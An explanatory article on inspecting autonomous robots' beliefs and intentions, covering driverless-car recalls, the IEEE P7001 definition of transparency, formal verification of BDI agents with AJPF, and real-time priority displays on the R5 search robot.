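# Making a robot's intentions open to inspection by users, designers and regulators

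## Why a robot's reasons matter when judging its safety

An autonomous robot, such as a driverless car, care robot, drone or search robot, decides for itself what to do and when, within limits that people set. Because nobody picks each action in advance, engineers and regulators have looked for ways to inspect a robot's intentions, meaning the goals it was pursuing and what its software treated as true when it acted. This work ranges from mathematical proof to the design of warning lights.

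To judge the safety of an ordinary program, such as one that opens a valve, an engineer mostly needs to know what it does and when. If the valve opens, the reason is a rule that a designer wrote for that situation. An autonomous program chooses among courses of action in situations that its designers did not list individually, so the engineer also needs to know why it chose the one it did.

Suppose a robot searching a building after an earthquake drives out while a person still lies under the rubble upstairs. A bystander's video from the street would not show why it left. Its sensors may have missed the person and its software recorded the building as empty, in which case leaving was correct. Or the software may have recorded a living person upstairs, and the robot left anyway because it ranked returning to base before its battery ran out above staying with a survivor.

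The repair and the blame both depend on why the robot in the video left the person behind. If its sensors missed the person, it needs a better sensor or a slower search, and reordering its goals would achieve nothing. If the ranking of its goals was at fault, that ranking has to change, because a better sensor would not stop the robot from leaving. Blame for missing the person falls, if on anyone, on whoever sent the robot into rubble that its sensors could not penetrate, while blame for a bad ranking falls on whoever wrote or approved it. An engineer with time and a building to test in could tell the two apart by staging the scene again with the person in plain view and the battery low, but an investigator with a single accident usually can't.

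### The same outcome from different causes

On October 2, 2023, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a driverless car from the company Cruise. The car braked, hit the pedestrian and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging the person forward. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and so commanded the car to leave the traffic lane when it should have stayed still. The car had acted on a false belief, and Cruise repaired the subsystem that detects collisions and chooses how to respond to them.

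Two years later, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, described a failure that was closer to a bad ranking of priorities. Its cars had been slowing or stopping for school buses with flashing lights and extended stop arms, then driving on too early. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars have features to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A car already yielding to a bus could determine that it was in the way, and it then "reasoned that it should proceed". Waymo updated the software in 3,067 vehicles so that it no longer ranked getting out of the bus's way above staying stopped.

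This case is less clear-cut than the rescue story. The features had been in the software for some time, but the trouble began only with an August 2025 release that changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. The software then started concluding, during these encounters, that it was blocking the bus. This new belief seems to have exposed a problem with an old ranking, and Waymo chose to repair the ranking. Real failures may often involve both beliefs and rankings, which is a reason to examine the whole chain from belief to action instead of just labelling the fault "sensor" or "decision".

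On January 12, 2026, about two months after the update, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, passed another school bus that was loading children. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reported its preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car had stopped and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", and the car drove on. To a bystander, this would look just like the earlier violations, but reordering the car's goals would not fix it, because the software had accepted a wrong answer about the signals. If the preliminary account holds, the repair would have to start with the remote worker's training, the video feed, or the decision to let the worker's answer settle the matter.

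In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked whether Waymo's system could comply with school-bus law and how Waymo had designed it to do so. A year later, Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that the regulator had opened a new inquiry into whether the update was adequate and what had caused the violations, most of which came after Waymo said the update was complete. A count of violations can show that a repair did not end the problem, but not whether the repair failed or a different fault caused the later violations.

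These cases also suggest that a robot could be said to do harm knowingly, in a limited engineering sense, when its software represented an action as dangerous and selected it anyway. Without that representation, the harm is accidental. The rescue robot with the bad ranking harms knowingly, at least if its software also represented what leaving would mean for the survivor. The Waymo cars are harder to classify because nothing in the company's account suggests that their software represented driving on as dangerous.

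The distinction has a loophole, because a robot with poor sensors forms few beliefs about danger and so will rarely choose danger knowingly. Anyone who judges a robot by its reasons therefore has to check whether its choices are sound given its beliefs and, separately, whether those beliefs are any good.

### Beliefs, goals, intentions and transparency

*Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) traces the terms belief, desire and intention to Michael Bratman's philosophy of human action. In his account, beliefs and desires are attitudes that move a person to act, while an intention controls those attitudes and belongs to a partly worked-out plan. In a robot, a belief is something the software treats as true, rightly or wrongly. A goal (or desire) is something the robot is meant to bring about, and an intention is what it has committed itself to pursuing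 now. The rescue robot might believe that a person is upstairs and that its battery is nearly flat, have the goals of finding survivors and returning to base, and intend to drive to the exit. Action selection is the process that led from its beliefs and goals to that intention, and then to turning its wheels. Programmers call a decision-making program written explicitly in these terms a BDI (belief, desire and intention) agent.

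Transparency has many competing definitions, but a working group of the IEEE, an engineers' professional body that also publishes technical standards, chose one specific enough to test. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) defines transparency as the transfer of information from an autonomous system, or from its designers, to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behaviour, and presented at a level of detail and in a form that is meaningful to the recipient. A reassuring but invented excuse doesn't meet this definition, and neither does giving a patient a million lines of raw sensor data. The group defines explainability as the extent to which non-experts can access the system's internal state and decision-making, which makes it one part of transparency.

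Including designers lets a manual or a development record count. In an earlier and stricter proposal, *Why is my robot behaving like that?*, Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2016) wanted the robot itself to have an always-on mechanism that exposes its decision-making in real time, with documentation as a supplement. They objected that relying on documents leaves the user to find, read and understand them, which an elderly patient may be unable to do.

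Winfield and colleagues also left open whether a system is transparent if people can inspect every part of it and still not understand the behaviour that emerges, as can happen with a neural network. Such a system does not seem transparent under their definition as worded, since the numbers inside a network mean little to anyone who reads them.

Transparency and predictability are separate properties of a robot. If the rescue robot always leaves after twenty minutes, the crew outside can predict when it will leave without knowing whether the cause is a timer, the battery or an overheating motor. A robot could also accurately report that it chose between two corridors at random, and nobody could predict which it would take next time.

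Verifying a robot means showing that it has some stated property, for instance that it never leaves a building while it believes a person is inside. A robot whose sensors missed the person could have that property and still leave them under the rubble. The proof also doesn't help a firefighter at the door who has never seen it. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2016), in *What Does the Robot Think?*, call an observer's need for a useful model of the robot "orthogonal" to verification. They add that the model need not be entirely accurate so long as it predicts behaviour. That seems right for a user, but an investigator needs to know what actually caused the behaviour.

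Verification also doesn't establish whether the system should have the property at all. Engineers treat that as a question of validation. Winfield and colleagues summarise validation as "is this the right system?" and verification as "is this system right?" Tesla's "rolling stop" function illustrates the difference. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) describes how cars could pass through all-way-stop junctions at up to 5.6 miles per hour without halting if the software detected no relevant cars, pedestrians or cyclists, visibility was good, and a few other conditions held. Tesla had designed the behaviour it recalled, and its repair was to disable the function. An investigator would find the reason for the behaviour in a decision people had made.

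### What each audience needs to know

Users mainly need to predict what the robot will do. Theodorou and colleagues warn that patients can come to harm if they misjudge a care robot. Frightened patients may refuse its help and miss treatment, while trusting patients may keep relying on it after it has broken down. The researchers argue that users should be able to ask about the robot's capabilities, its goals and progress towards them, its sensor readings, its reliability, and anything unexpected that has happened, so that their trust matches its abilities. Winfield and colleagues imagine a user asking a care robot what it would do if the user fell.

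People working beside a robot can need to know its reasons more urgently. Sado and colleagues describe a person on a search-and-rescue mission whose artificial teammate fails or does something odd. That person must know why before deciding how to respond. The firefighter at the door would have to make opposite decisions within the next minute depending on whether the robot's reason was "building empty" or "battery low, one person upstairs."

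Designers need to find faults, so they want to see which action the robot is selecting, what triggered it, and how the robot moves from one action to the next, much as a programmer steps through ordinary code. This requires low-level detail, including sensor readings, which Theodorou and colleagues say users without a technical background neither understand nor remember. One display is unlikely to serve both groups, because showing everyone all the detail would overwhelm users.

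Certifiers and investigators both have to assign causes, certifiers before any accident and investigators after one. A certifier needs at least a specification and evidence of how the maker tested the system, and perhaps also the source code and, for a system that learns, details of its training data. An investigator needs the events leading up to the accident and, ideally, the robot's internal decision process beforehand, but information about that process has often been missing. *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, from the IEEE's standards association, reports that the data recorders in driverless cars showed investigators what went wrong but not why.

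The IEEE group adds lawyers and expert witnesses, who must interpret the investigators' findings, and the general public, who should at least be able to tell they are dealing with a machine. The published standard grades transparency separately for each of these groups.

These needs can conflict. A plain-language explanation helps a user, but it is also an interpretation that the system generates, and members of the IEEE group worried that it could introduce errors or bias, so an investigator may well prefer the log without the explanation.

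### Whether a robot can have intentions at all

A sceptic may object that robots don't want anything, and that speaking of their intentions treats a program as a person.

This may be correct as a point about minds, but inspection does not depend on it. "Belief" and "intention" refer to states that play a certain role in choosing actions. In a BDI agent, these states are entries in the program's memory, and an engineer can check their role directly by changing the entry for "person upstairs" and seeing whether the robot still leaves. These states imply nothing about consciousness, and neither does a chess program's plan to win a rook. The IEEE group wrote its definitions without taking possible machine consciousness into account. Similarly, "knowingly" refers to what the software had on record when it selected the action, and using the word does not shift blame from people to the robot.

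Two parts of the objection still hold. First, words like "intention" may mislead even when engineers use them carefully, because people readily build human-like models of machines. Wortham and colleagues warn that a wrong model leaves a robot's owner open to deception or harm, and a robot that announces its "intentions" could make this worse. Second, a robot controlled by a neural network has no entry in memory labelled "intention", so the word is of no use until someone shows that a state with the right role exists.

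Researchers, companies and regulators disagree about how to find out a robot's reasons, and about whether doing so is worth the effort. One approach is to build explicit beliefs, goals and intentions into the software and prove what the robot will choose. Another shows people what the robot intends as it acts. A third has the robot answer questions about why it did one thing and not another. For robots that learned their behaviour from data, some researchers try to extract the reasons from the trained network. Standards bodies and lawmakers can require makers to keep records that investigators can examine after an accident. The remaining view is that a robot's safety should be judged by its behaviour alone. Waymo leaned towards this view when it announced its school-bus recall. Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reported that the company cited twelve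 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers have.

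## Building explicit reasons into the robot and proving what it will choose

Designers can let people find out a robot's reasons by writing them into its software from the start. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) proposed having a single small belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent make the robot's important choices, then proving by computer what that agent will choose in every situation it can represent.

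The three computer scientists pointed out that neural networks and complex control systems can also act autonomously, but the reasons for their actions are often opaque. A BDI agent picks each action by consulting beliefs and goals that an engineer can read. Because those beliefs are mostly simple facts, either present or absent, a computer can check all the agent's possible choices, while a road test or a test flight samples only a few. Fisher (2019) stated the aim in *Verifiable Autonomy and Responsible Robotics*: "We expose the intention of the system."

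### A small agent above the control systems

The design has three layers. The hardware at the bottom senses and moves. Control systems in the middle, which may include neural networks, make continuous adjustments. The agent at the top makes the occasional large decisions. In an unmanned aircraft, for instance, the autopilot can hold a course, keep the aircraft level and steer around obstacles without help. The agent picks the destination and intervenes again only if the destination has to change or something goes wrong.

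The layers also work with different kinds of information. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) gives a longer technical account of the method and applies it to a satellite. The satellite's control system handles readings such as a fuel pressure of 65.3. A separate piece of software, the abstraction engine, turns the readings into facts for the agent, such as "a thruster is broken".

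This division makes proof practical because it gives the agent a finite number of situations to choose in. A moving machine can have infinitely many positions and speeds, but the agent receives only a signal of whether a reading has crossed a threshold. For the other layers, engineers can keep using the methods they already trust: mathematical analysis and simulation for the control systems, and physical tests for the hardware.

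It is hard to say how many real robots have this structure. In the 2014 interview *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher told the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, that he had only anecdotal evidence. Engineers in the aerospace and car industries had given him the impression that use of the structure was growing, often under other names.

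### How the agent decides

A BDI program contains beliefs, goals, plans for reaching the goals, actions that it can hand down to the control systems, and a procedure for choosing among competing goals and plans. Fisher, Dennis and Webster illustrate a plan with an agent whose goal is to eat. The plan opens with the conditions for using it:

`Goal(eat) : Belief(has_money), Belief(not has_food)`

The plan is available when the agent has the goal of eating and believes it has money and no food. The agent first adopts a new goal of getting to the shop. This may need a plan of its own, which the agent looks up in the same way. At the shop it buys food, an action that another part of the system carries out. Then it adopts the goal of getting home, eats, and records the belief that it has eaten. Someone who wants to know why the agent is on its way to the shop can look in its memory and find the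 goal of eating and the beliefs that it has money and no food.

The researchers write their agents in GWENDOLEN, a BDI language descended from AgentSpeak. A GWENDOLEN agent repeats a reasoning cycle in which it adds what its sensors detect to its beliefs, processes messages from other agents, selects an intention to work on and a plan that fits it, and carries out the next steps. An intention is a stack of steps still to perform, together with the event that prompted them. New information can trigger a different plan in a later cycle.

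Dennis and colleagues programmed a search robot of this kind for a simplified version of RoboCup Rescue, a standard test scenario in which robots look for survivors after a disaster. The search area is a grid of squares. The robot's goal is to reach a state in which it can leave, and it keeps moving to unchecked squares until it detects a person or has marked every square as empty. It can't infer that a person is present, because that belief can come only from its sensors.

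### Trying every combination of perceptions

Model checking is an automatic search through every possible run of a program for one that breaks a stated property. Many model checkers need an engineer to write a simplified model of the program first, and a mistake in the model can hide a fault in the program. The group's checker, AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder), works on the agent program itself. It extends Java PathFinder, a checker that runs a Java program, records each point where the run could have gone differently, and goes back to try the alternatives. The software that executes GWENDOLEN agents is a Java program, so Java PathFinder can run it. AJPF adds a way to look up the agent's beliefs, goals and intentions during the run.

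During this search the agent has no real sensors, so engineers must supply its perceptions. They go through the code to list every fact that could reach the agent from the rest of the robot, then write a stand-in for the outside world that delivers or withholds each fact at random. AJPF follows both branches of each random choice, so the search covers what the agent would do whatever its sensors reported, including reports that make little sense, such as a driver braking and accelerating at once. If a run breaks the property, AJPF returns it as a counterexample, which shows the engineer the sequence of events that led to the bad choice.

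*Verifying Autonomous Systems*, a later keynote paper by Dennis, gives a small example. A robot has one plan for stopping when it believes there is an obstacle and another for following a path when it believes there is a path. Its sensors can report either, both or neither, so AJPF checks four runs against the property that if the robot believes there is an obstacle, it will try to stop. If the programmer has given the path plan priority, three runs pass, but the run in which the sensors report both an obstacle and a path fails because the robot keeps following the path.

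Dennis reports that such wrong priorities are typical of the errors the method finds. Waymo repaired a similar fault in 2025, in which getting out of a school bus's way took priority over staying stopped. AJPF could have helped only if the ranking had been in a program of this kind and someone had thought to specify the property to check.

### A language for beliefs and intentions

To state such properties, engineers need a language that can refer to both time and the agent's reasons. AJPF's property language is a temporal logic, which has operators for "always" and "eventually", with added operators that refer to the agent's internal state.

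| Formula | When it is true |
|---|---|
| `B f` | The agent believes f, meaning that f follows from the beliefs in its memory |
| `G f` | f is among the agent's goals |
| `I f` | f is among the agent's goals and the agent has selected a plan for achieving it |
| `A f` | The last action to change the environment was the agent's action f |
| `□ p` | p holds at every moment from now on |
| `◇ p` | p holds at some moment, now or later |

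The usual logical signs join these together: ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ⇒ for "if … then".

A conventional safety proof aims at `□¬bad`, which means that nothing bad ever happens. For a robot in the real world, such a proof would need an accurate model of the real world, which nobody has. Dennis and colleagues replace it with `□B¬bad`, which means that at every moment the agent believes nothing bad is happening. Fisher, Dennis and Webster then draw the consequence for what the agent may intend:

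`B(φ ⇒ ◇bad) ⇒ □¬Iφ`

If the agent believes that achieving φ will eventually lead to something bad, it will never intend φ. For example, a rescue robot whose software contains the belief that leaving the building would lead to a survivor's death must never intend to leave. This rule expresses in logic the idea that a robot should not knowingly do harm.

The rule works better as a principle than as input to the checker, because AJPF's belief operator applies only to simple facts, such as "found" or "safe", whereas the rule requires a belief about what an action would lead to. The rule is also too strict. The □ bars the intention permanently, so the robot could not leave even after other rescuers had carried the survivor out. And if the agent believes that every option ends badly, including waiting, the rule forbids them all. Fisher, Dennis and Webster planned to move towards a comparative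 version, in which the agent never picks an option that it believes is more likely to end badly than the others.

In practice, researchers prove similar but narrower properties. Dennis and colleagues programmed a cruise-control agent and proved `□(A accelerate ⇒ B safe)`, meaning that whenever the agent accelerates, it believes the car is a safe distance behind the one in front. Other researchers had already proved that keeping the safe distance given by a particular formula prevents collisions. The two proofs can be combined, provided that the car uses that formula to compute "safe" and its sensors supply the right numbers.

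### Rescue robots, a satellite and an unmanned aircraft

For the search robot, the researchers proved that if it believes it can leave, then it believes either that it has found a person or that the area is empty:

`□(B can_leave ⇒ (B found ∨ B area_empty))`

The robot may be wrong about the area because its sensors can miss a person under rubble. Proving anything about real people therefore required added assumptions: that the robot detects a person exactly when the two are in the same square, that it is always in the square it believes it is in, and that the person stays still. From these, an automatic theorem prover derived that the robot will find the person on a grid of nine squares. If the person can move, the derivation fails, because the two might never be in the same square at once. An advantage of this method is that the theorem must state that the person stays still, so a certifier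 can challenge that assumption. In a simulation, the same assumption might be hidden in the code.

The first formula does not rule out the robot that recorded a living person upstairs and left anyway because its battery was low, since that robot believed it had found someone. Ruling out this behaviour requires a further property. For a team in which a second robot lifts the rubble, Dennis and colleagues proved that whenever the searcher believes it has found a person, it will eventually believe that it has sent the lifter a message. A robot that simply drove off would violate this property, but a proof can only catch such a failure if someone has thought to specify the property it violates.

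No one can prove that the lifting robot will free the person, or even that it will come to believe it has, since the rubble may never clear. The researchers could prove that once the robot believes a person is at some location, it will eventually either intend to free them or believe that they are free.

The satellite case has the same shape. A satellite should stay on a set path, but something may always knock it off. The researchers therefore divided the problem. An analysis of the sensors has to show that the satellite will notice when it has left the path, and AJPF can show that the agent will then form the intention to return:

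`□(B ¬on_path ⇒ ◇I on_path)`

The satellite may not succeed in getting back, but it will always try.

The researchers tried to prove that, under suitable conditions, the satellite's agent would always eventually get onto its path. The attempt failed and revealed a bug. Gas venting from a broken fuel line can push the satellite off its path. The agent must then deal with the thruster, perhaps by switching to another fuel line, and calculate a new route. If a message arrived during this process asking the satellite to take up a different position, the agent's goals and plans could interact so that it tried to move to two places at once.

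The satellite software was not originally written with proof in mind, which makes it a fairer test than a program written to be verified. Dennis and colleagues had already tested it in simulation, where a "gremlin" program broke parts of the satellite at chosen moments, and on physical test satellites, which they could push off course. AJPF still found situations that the agent had no plan for. In one, the agent learned that a thruster was broken after it had already aborted its manoeuvre. In another, a thruster that the agent had successfully fixed was reporting a fault again. The team added plans for these cases. More testing might eventually have found the same gaps, but only if information happened to change at the awkward moments that an exhaustive search covers systematically.

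The researchers tried to use the method for certification with the unmanned aircraft. Regulators expect such an aircraft to be at least equivalent to one with a pilot. Fisher (2015), in *Verifiable Autonomy*, called it "clearly impossible" to prove that an agent behaves just as a pilot would. The researchers turned instead to the Rules of the Air, the British regulations that set out how pilots should behave. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) puts their length at some 15,000 words and judges it impractical to translate all of them into logic. Fisher, Dennis and Webster report on three of the rules, for an agent flying in a simulated environment.

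| Rule | Formula that AJPF proved |
|---|---|
| When another aircraft approaches head-on and there is danger of collision, turn right | `□(B objectIsApproaching ⇒ B direction(right))` |
| Near an aerodrome, make all turns to the left unless told otherwise | `□((B changeHeading ∧ B nearAerodrome ∧ ¬B toldOtherwise) ⇒ ¬B direction(right))` |
| Do not taxi without permission | `□(B taxiing ⇒ B taxiClearanceGiven)` |

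Even these short rules change slightly when translated into formulas. The first formula omits the condition about danger of collision, so it requires a right turn more often than the regulation does. The second forbids right turns instead of requiring left ones.

The first two can also conflict. Suppose an aircraft is making a routine turn near an aerodrome when another approaches head-on. One formula requires it to turn right and the other forbids it. The agent can satisfy both only if it stops treating its turn as routine navigation once it has to avoid something, or if air traffic control has told it to turn right. A human pilot would probably see that avoiding the collision comes first. Writing the rules in logic means someone has to decide this in advance, and the researchers see exposing such inconsistencies as one of the benefits.

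### Examining an agent where a pilot's intentions are assumed

A developer who wants certification has to persuade an authority, with evidence, that it has found and dealt with the relevant dangers. Fisher, Dennis and Webster observe that when a human pilot is part of the system, the safety case usually rests on the assumption that the pilot, given the right information and controls, will act to keep the aircraft safe. It rarely includes any further analysis of the pilot's choices.

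An agent that takes over those choices doesn't have to be taken on trust in the same way. A certifier can ask for proof that it never taxis without believing it has clearance, and can inspect the plans that would lead it to taxi. On this argument, certifiers could examine an autonomous aircraft's intentions more closely than a pilot's. In a 2019 talk, Fisher distinguished a robot's reliability from whether it is trying to help people, and suggested that formal proof adds most to confidence that it is trying to help.

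*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of why a certifier would care about a car's reasons. One car breaks the speed limit because it has the wrong limit in memory, while another does so because it believes speeding is the only way to avoid an accident. The difference may not change the legal verdict, because German law at the time, according to the paper, did not allow a driver to break the limit even in a life-threatening situation.

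The comparison with pilots is a little generous to the agent. Authorities can reasonably assume that pilots will try to fly safely, because they license them after training and tests, and a pilot on board has their own life to protect. Pilots still have those motives in situations that no rule covers. An agent has only the goals and plans that someone gave it, so being able to examine its intentions partly makes up for the lack of motives that certifiers can usually assume in people.

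### Where the proof stops

A verified BDI agent might well have driven on too if it had been driving the Waymo car that passed a school bus in Austin in January 2026. A remote worker had wrongly told the car that the bus's signals were not active. An agent would receive that answer as an incoming message. If its plans relied on the message to decide whether the signals were active, driving on would have been the correct choice given its beliefs, and AJPF would have found no error.

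Fisher, Dennis and Webster's method checks the agent's choices and leaves the accuracy of its beliefs to other kinds of analysis. This division is sensible, but the safety of a child crossing the road depends on both. The accuracy of the agent's beliefs also usually depends on learned components, because robots increasingly rely on neural networks to interpret camera images. Proving what the agent does when it believes "pedestrian ahead" does not show how often the network will miss a pedestrian.

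The number of cases to check is another constraint. Four yes-or-no perceptions can arrive in 16 combinations each time the agent acts, and every extra perception doubles that number. For a satellite whose thrusters never failed, AJPF explored 33 states in 10 seconds. When any of three thrusters could break, checking one property took 16,609 states and 1 hour 18 minutes. The check of another property left out failures in two of the thrusters, because the full version was too large to construct in a reasonable time. A modern machine would be faster than the 2013 laptop used for these checks, but each extra perception would still double the number of combinations. Dennis and colleagues called slowness their most urgent problem.

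MIRI's interviewer asked Fisher how transparent a logical agent would be if it had 100,000 rules. Fisher answered that high-level rules stay relatively readable as their number grows, but that proof methods scale less well, and proofs about very large agents are likely to be infeasible. Fisher therefore wanted to keep the agent as small as possible, and hoped that a good symbolic language could do with 1,000 rules, or even 100, what might otherwise need 100,000 nodes in a network. Separate lower-level modules would still do the planning, and the agent would choose among the options they produced.

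This keeps the proof manageable, but it leaves some important reasoning outside what the proof covers. If a planner offers the agent three bad routes and misses a good one, the agent can choose the best of the three and still take a bad route. The agent's reasons would show an investigator why it preferred the second route to the third, but not why the planner missed the good one.

Engineers can also shrink the search by ruling out combinations of perceptions that they don't expect. Dennis describes a cruise-control agent for which one proof took 32 minutes 17 seconds and 4,906 states. Assuming that the driver never presses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe cut this to 8 minutes 22 seconds and 1,677 states. Because drivers may not cooperate, a separate program watches the car in use and raises an alarm if an assumption fails, since the proof doesn't cover that situation.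 The program raised the alarm correctly in a motorway simulation where the driver could accelerate at will. Dennis leaves open what the car should do after an alarm, such as logging the event, handing control to a person or entering a fail-safe mode.

The property language can express "eventually" but not "within two seconds", and it cannot express probabilities. Both matter for robots, whose sensors are reliable only most of the time. Dennis and colleagues wanted to prove, for example, that if sensor data are correct 98 per cent of the time and actions succeed 98 per cent of the time, then 97 per cent of the time the agent never believes it has reached a bad state. In the MIRI interview, Fisher said that the group could check either an agent's reasons or probabilities, and was working on checking both together. One target was to prove that, when someone asks a robot for something, there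 is at least an 80 per cent chance that it believes the request was made and then intends to reply within 30 seconds. Fisher added that logics combining probability, real time, belief and intention had not been studied in much detail.

Combining several kinds of proof can fill some of the gaps. For a platoon of vehicles driving in close formation, Dennis and others used AJPF to check the agents' decisions and a second tool, UppAal, to check that a vehicle could complete a joining manoeuvre in time. UppAal worked on a simplified version of the agent that left out much of the code for handling unexpected events. The timing result therefore depends on the simplified agent resembling the real one, and checking the actual program was meant to avoid that kind of dependence.

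### Agents alongside learned and unverified components

Recent researchers have mostly accepted that large parts of a robot will remain unproven, and have looked for the best place to put a provable agent among them. In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) design a robot to patrol a nuclear waste store. They confine neural networks to narrow jobs such as classifying images, and give every large decision to a BDI agent. All the robot's information passes through one central unit, which stores the raw sensor data beside the beliefs that the agent drew from them. This would help with the problem of false beliefs, at least after the event, because an investigator could compare the image with the belief "obstacle ahead" and see whether the fault lay in the perception. The stored information can also be used to answer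 an operator's questions. However, the researchers left building the design for later.

Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, built a robot and gave the agent a smaller role. Ordinary, unverified navigation software drives a wheeled robot on inspection rounds while a GWENDOLEN agent watches. The agent's only plan is to tell the robot to stop when it perceives "too close", meaning that an obstacle is within 5 centimetres. The researchers used AJPF to prove `□(B too_close ⇒ ◇B stopped)`, which means that whenever the agent believes an obstacle is too close, it eventually believes the robot has stopped. With a second tool, they proved that a model of the software passing commands to the wheels sends only zero speeds while a stop request is in force.

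In a simulated nuclear store, the agent intervened often enough that the team adjusted the navigation software's settings, and it still had to intervene afterwards. In a laboratory, researchers moved obstacles into the robot's way, and the robot stopped whenever it detected one within the limit. This is good evidence that a tiny verified agent can usefully restrain a large unverified system.

The proof shows less than it may seem to. The agent's plan adds the belief "stopped" immediately after issuing the command, so the formula would remain true even if the wheels kept turning. The "eventually" in the formula also sets no deadline, and a robot 5 centimetres from a drum of nuclear waste needs one. The prototype's navigation software and its agent share one laser scanner, so both will miss any obstacle that the scanner misses. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge the missing deadline and the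 shared hardware, and want separate sensors and computers in a finished system. They also warn that stopping can be unsafe, for instance beside a hazard.

Moving the agent from decision-maker to guard makes the robot's intentions harder to inspect. The agent's memory can show why the robot stopped, but not why it was heading for the drum, because the navigation software made that choice. Under the original proposal, all the important decisions would have come with reasons, whereas a guard supplies them only for its own interventions.

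Benjumea and colleagues state that AJPF does not support probabilities, a gap Fisher had described in 2014. They add that image processing and route planning are poor candidates for rewriting as BDI agents. Probabilistic model checking, which calculates how likely a system is to reach a given state, is well established outside agent programming. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) reviews twenty-five years of its techniques and applications. By 2013, Dennis and colleagues had begun exploring a link between AJPF and PRISM, a checker of this type. The difficulty in adding probabilities is keeping the agent's beliefs and intentions open to inspection.

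Other researchers have put learning inside the agent. The 2025 survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* cites work that extends the BDI model with Q-learning, a method in which a program uses rewards to learn which actions work best. This could make an agent more adaptable, but if learning can change which plan the agent selects, a proof has to cover every selection that learning might produce, or engineers have to repeat the proof after each change.

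The problem is worse with large language models because they can take over the choosing entirely. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), another survey, describes systems that treat the language model as a "non-deterministic oracle". The checker follows every answer the model might return, much as AJPF follows every combination of perceptions. A property that passes this search holds whatever the model returns. But if the model picks the robot's goals, the search covers only the goals the surrounding program allows it to pick, and the proof doesn't include the reason for picking one over another.

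The same survey describes ProbGuard, which learns from records of past runs how likely the agent is to move from one state to another, rather than assuming that anything might happen. It warns when an unsafe state is becoming probable. Unlike AJPF, ProbGuard can estimate how likely the danger is, but it does so from patterns in past behavior, without using the agent's beliefs or intentions.

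## Showing people the robot's intentions while it acts

Someone who meets a robot in a corridor can't study a proof about its choices the way a certifier can. Joanna Bryson, Robert Wortham and Andreas Theodorou argue that designers have a duty to let anyone who meets a robot see its current priorities. In *Improving Robot Transparency*, Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) had in mind people who had not expected to meet a robot and had not trained with it.

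The researchers start from the fact that people readily build misleading, human-like models of machines. Even six-month-old babies over-identify with machines, so the researchers doubt that the habit comes from culture. They conclude that the designer has to make the robot understandable.

### The fourth principle of robotics

The idea of a duty of transparency goes back to a 2010 meeting organised by two British research funders, one of them the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). The participants wrote five principles of robotics, and the EPSRC published them online in 2011. The fourth forbids designers to deceive and exploit vulnerable users, and adds that robots' "machine nature should be transparent". Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2016), in *Principles of Robotics*, explain that the group had robot toys and companions in mind. Once an owner had become attached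 to such a robot, the manufacturer could claim that it had needs or desires and charge the family for meeting them. They therefore say that anyone who owns or interacts with a robot should be able to "lift the curtain" and find out what it really is.

Some roboticists objected that certain robots work only if they deceive, for instance by making a lonely person feel less alone. In *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, Bryson (2016) treats this as a question to test by experiment. The objectors would first have to show that a robot cannot engage people's emotions without deceiving them. Bryson finds that unlikely, since people become attached to fictional characters.

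The principle requires much less than a live view of a robot's priorities. Boden and colleagues suggested a visible barcode or a register where owners could look up a robot's functions, and neither would show what the robot was doing at that moment. Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2017), in *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots*, concede that the wording allows online documentation, but conclude that the principle requires access to a robot's ordinary decision-making. That seems to extend the principle more than interpret it. The case for live access depends mainly on the separate claim that people will predict robots better, and trust them more appropriately, if they can see what goals the robots are pursuing.

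### Six drives on the R5 robot

The group tested the idea on R5, a cheap tracked robot that searches a space for people. A program called the Instinct planner selects the robot's actions. Instinct is a reactive planner, which means it keeps checking which of its ready-made plans suits the present situation instead of working out a long sequence of steps in advance. R5's plan has six drives, or possible goals, at its top level. Each drive has a priority and a releaser, the condition that lets it start.

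| Drive, highest priority first | Condition for release | What R5 then does |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | It is close to an obstacle and is not confirming that a person is present | Shuts down for a fixed time to save its battery |
| Protect Motors | The motors draw too much current, perhaps because the robot is stuck | Stops, signals for help and waits |
| Moving So Look | It is moving but its head is not scanning | Scans ahead for obstacles |
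| Detect Human | It has travelled some way since it last confirmed a person, an obstacle is near, and its sensor picks up heat | Moves and shows coloured lights to draw the person round to its front |
| Emergency Avoid | Its corner sensors detect a nearby obstacle | Backs away and turns towards the clearer side |
| Roam | It is not sleeping | Drives around, steering away from obstacles |

Sleep is a special case because its priority starts very low and climbs steadily until R5 has slept. The release condition for sleep keeps the robot from shutting down in the middle of the floor, where someone could trip over it.

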